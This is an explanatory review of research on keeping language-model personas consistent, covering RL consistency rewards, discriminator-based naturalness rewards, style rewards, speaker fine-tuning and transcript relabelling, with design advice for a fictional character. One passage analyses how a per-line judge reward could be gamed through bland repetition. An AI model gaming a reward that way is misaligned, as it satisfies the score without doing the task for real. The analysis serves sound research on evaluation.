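Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, took the other route. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to play a chat partner with a life story, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a therapy patient. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged every line of each conversation. The conversation's consistency was

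$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t)$$

where $P$ is the character's description, $r_t$ is the character's line number $t$ and $T$ is the number of lines. $J$ is 1 if the judge finds the line consistent with the description and 0 if not. A patient who contradicts the description in two lines out of ten scores 0.8.

| Role | Before training | Fine-tuned on simulated conversations | After reinforcement learning |
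|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report that their method reduced inconsistency by over 55%. That figure probably refers to the chat partner's consistency score, which rose by 58.5%. If inconsistency means the share of inconsistent lines, the scores imply that it fell by 95% for the chat partner, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient. Reinforcement learning was much better than ordinary fine-tuning for the student and patient, but no better for the chat partner. Trained patients still became less consistent in longer conversations, falling from 0.95 at ten lines to 0.88 at sixty, but untrained ones fell further, from 0.74 to 0.57.

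The scores before training also show that reminders have limits. The software restated the model's role at every reply and generated a new reply whenever one fell out of the role, but this small model was still often inconsistent.

The reward has a serious weakness because the judge sees each line without the rest of the conversation. A line loses no marks for repeating an earlier one or ignoring the other person. Suppose a lively story about a late flour delivery has a 90% chance of passing as consistent with Erik's description, while "I work nights at the bakery" is certain to pass. Sixty lively stories would score 0.9 on average, and sixty repetitions of the bakery line would score 1.0.

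A sample conversation from before the training shows how this can happen. Anaís is a social work student from Chicago who switches between English and Spanish and loves Pablo Neruda's poetry. She scored a perfect 1.0 in a conversation with a chef. All five of her lines were about how food connects people, and she twice said "Thank you for your interest in my story".

Abdulhai and colleagues didn't measure whether training increased such repetition. Another model judged ten conversations per role after training and gave the patients only 40% for adaptivity, but there is no score from before training to compare. So the reward could favour blandness, but it isn't clear how much it did. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can also penalise reasonable change, such as a patient feeling a little better after a good session.

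The judge also made mistakes. In another sample, it wrote that a student's question suited her way of learning, then marked the question as a contradiction.

### Better rewards

A reward can include a penalty for repetition. For *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained UserLM-2.0, a successor to UserLM-8b, with the reward

$$r=r_{\text{quality}}\times(r_{\text{coverage}}+r_{\text{naturalness}}+r_{\text{termination}})$$

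The quality term is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. It multiplies the rest of the reward, so any of these failures makes the total 0. The other terms reward the user for conveying what it wants, resembling real users and ending the conversation at the right point.

To score naturalness, the researchers trained a small program called a discriminator to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. They retrained it every 25 steps so that the simulator couldn't keep exploiting the same weakness. They then tried other ways to reward naturalness and measured how often at least one of three detectors classified a simulated conversation as real.

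| Reward for naturalness | Conversations that fooled a detector |
|---|---|
| Regularly retrained discriminator | 71.8% |
| None | 42.0% |
| Model judge choosing between real and simulated conversations | 24.5% |
| Model judge rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| Discriminator trained only once | 11.3% |

Rewarding naturalness as scored by a model judge was therefore worse than not rewarding it at all. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) similarly describes earlier work in which training on judges' scores made a model less likely to produce what real people had said.

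The discriminator didn't solve the problem either. UserLM-2.0 already fooled a detector in 68.2% of conversations before reinforcement learning, so the training mainly helped it stay on task. Its messages became less natural by the strictest detector's measure, with the average probability that they came from a real user falling from 25% to 9%. UserLM-2.0 also plays ordinary users with a task, and the researchers didn't test it on characters with their own way of speaking.

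Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRPO*, deal with style more directly. A common form of reinforcement learning generates a group of replies to the same message and gives each reply an advantage based on how its reward compares with the group's:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes a reply more likely if it scores above the average for its group. If someone asks Erik about sourdough and all the replies in the group are long and chatty, training still favors the most useful one, even though it sounds nothing like Erik. Tang and colleagues therefore score style separately, against a running average of the character's past style scores. They also add a reply written without the character's description to each group, as an example of what to avoid.

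The method beat the alternatives tested on role-play with two small models. But the overall reward depends partly on how much a reply overlaps with a reference reply, which may encourage a model to copy a character's phrases as well as its manner.

### Learning from real speakers

A designer can also train a model on the words of the person it will play. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) turned public recordings of court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions into transcripts that name each speaker. They fine-tuned three large open models on the transcripts and had them simulate whole meetings. For comparison, they gave the original models only a prompt that included a profile of the speaker, sample remarks and figures such as how often the speaker asked questions.

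The researchers then trained classifiers on the real speakers' words. The classifiers labelled 26% to 38% of the prompted models' lines as ones the intended speaker could have said, compared with 51% to 61% of the fine-tuned models' lines. When choosing among everyone in the setting, they identified the right speaker for 11% to 20% of the prompted models' lines and 20% to 33% of the fine-tuned models' lines. Fine-tuning made speakers more recognisable, but most of their lines still weren't distinctive enough to identify them.

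The evidence on drift is less clear. Merrill and Srivastava compared the first and last tenths of each meeting. With one model, GPT-OSS, the prompted speakers became 14 to 18 percentage points harder to identify by the end, while the fine-tuned ones changed by no more than 5 points. But with Llama, the fine-tuned speakers became harder to identify by slightly more than the prompted ones did, and all the estimates were very uncertain. Every model saw only the latest 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. This kept the transcript from outgrowing the speaker's profile, as it does in an ordinary chat without such a limit, and may have reduced drift in both the prompted and fine-tuned speakers.

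The classifiers could also recognise speakers by the topics they raise. A board member who keeps mentioning her district is easy to identify however she talks. In a separate test, people picked the real excerpt from a pair only 45.5% of the time. These excerpts were four turns long, and readers of the simulated phone calls could barely spot models at that length either.

For Tom, this method would require his permission and many of his messages, though it may not need hundreds of thousands of words, since three weeks of messages to one friend helped Lee and colleagues' model predict some features of a person's messages to another friend. Fine-tuning can also add faults. For example, GPT-4.1 repeated itself heavily after training on human meetings.

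### Keeping track of who said what

When two models talk, a character can also lose its style by taking on its partner's role. Chat software normally labels one speaker "user" and the other "assistant". If both models receive the same labelled transcript, one model's lines may appear under its partner's label, and it may continue in the wrong voice.

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) fixes this by storing the conversation under neutral names and relabelling it before each reply, without changing the words or their order. On Maya's turn, the transcript marks her lines "self" and Tom's "partner", and the labels are reversed on Tom's turn.

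The test used conversations between a client seeking help and a responder, with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine pairings. With an ordinary transcript, human reviewers found that a speaker took on its partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pairing. With the new labels, they found no such cases. A model judge still flagged some in every pairing, up to 24% of conversations, which is another reason to have people check a model judge's results.

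Relabelling had a smaller effect on drift. Luo and Laban asked the clients about their concerns, emotions and motivation before and during the conversation, and measured how much the meaning of their answers changed. Relabelling reduced the change in most cases, but not reliably for DeepSeek's answers about motivation. These answers are self-descriptions, so they provide little evidence about tone.

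### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | What the researchers measured | Tested on tone or figurative style? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated description or short reminder (Leins and colleagues) | Control of the prompt | ADHD symptoms, scored by models | No |
| Instruction about a specific behaviour (Leins and colleagues) | Control of the prompt, a measure of the behaviour and a monitor | ADHD symptoms, scored by models | No |
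| Reward for consistency (Abdulhai and colleagues) | A trainable model, a judge and several powerful processors | Consistency with the description | Not separately |
| Reward for resembling real users (Gul and colleagues) | A trainable model and many real conversations | Naturalness and staying on task | Users' general style, not a character's |
| Separate reward for style (Tang and colleagues) | A trainable model and reference replies | Role-play skills such as memory and personality | Partly, through the reward |
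| Fine-tuning on real speakers (Merrill and Srivastava) | A trainable model and many of the person's words | Whether classifiers recognised the speaker | Indirectly, mixed with subject matter |
| Relabelled transcript (Luo and Laban) | Control of the software connecting two models | Self-descriptions and swapped roles | No |

The percentages from these studies can't be directly compared, because a slower fall in symptom scores and a smaller share of contradictory lines are different kinds of improvement. None of the studies tested whether a character keeps using irony, avoiding metaphors or choosing emoji in the same way over a long conversation.

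### What Erik's designer could do now

The designer should start with the prompt and describe Erik by habits that are easy to check. "Rarely writes more than six words" is more useful than "terse". The sample replies should include situations where a model is likely to lose the style, such as a request for a recipe or news of a friend's divorce.

Repeating the style instructions just before every reply would be sensible, since the reminders in Leins and colleagues' experiment seemed to wear off quickly. The software could also count Erik's words. If his last three replies averaged 25 words, it could add, "Your recent replies were too long. Use six words or fewer." This copies the experiment's most successful condition without needing a model to judge anything, and takes its target from Erik's description instead of his first few messages. Metaphors are harder to count, so a model could flag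 them and a person could check a sample. If a second model plays Erik's friend, the designer should relabel the transcript for each model. Fine-tuning is worth considering only if all this fails and there are plenty of good training examples.

The designer could test the corrections by running the same conversations with and without them, several times each, and asking the same questions near the beginning and after sixty messages. Word count alone would be a poor measure, because the software already controls it. People who haven't seen the instructions should read early and late replies in random order and judge whether they sound like the same person and whether each one answers the message before it. The designer should also count repeated phrases, since Erik could stay within the word limit by answering "Fine." to every message.

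A few test messages should give Erik a good reason to write more than usual. If a friend tells him she was in a car accident and he replies "Okay. Bad.", the correction is too strong.
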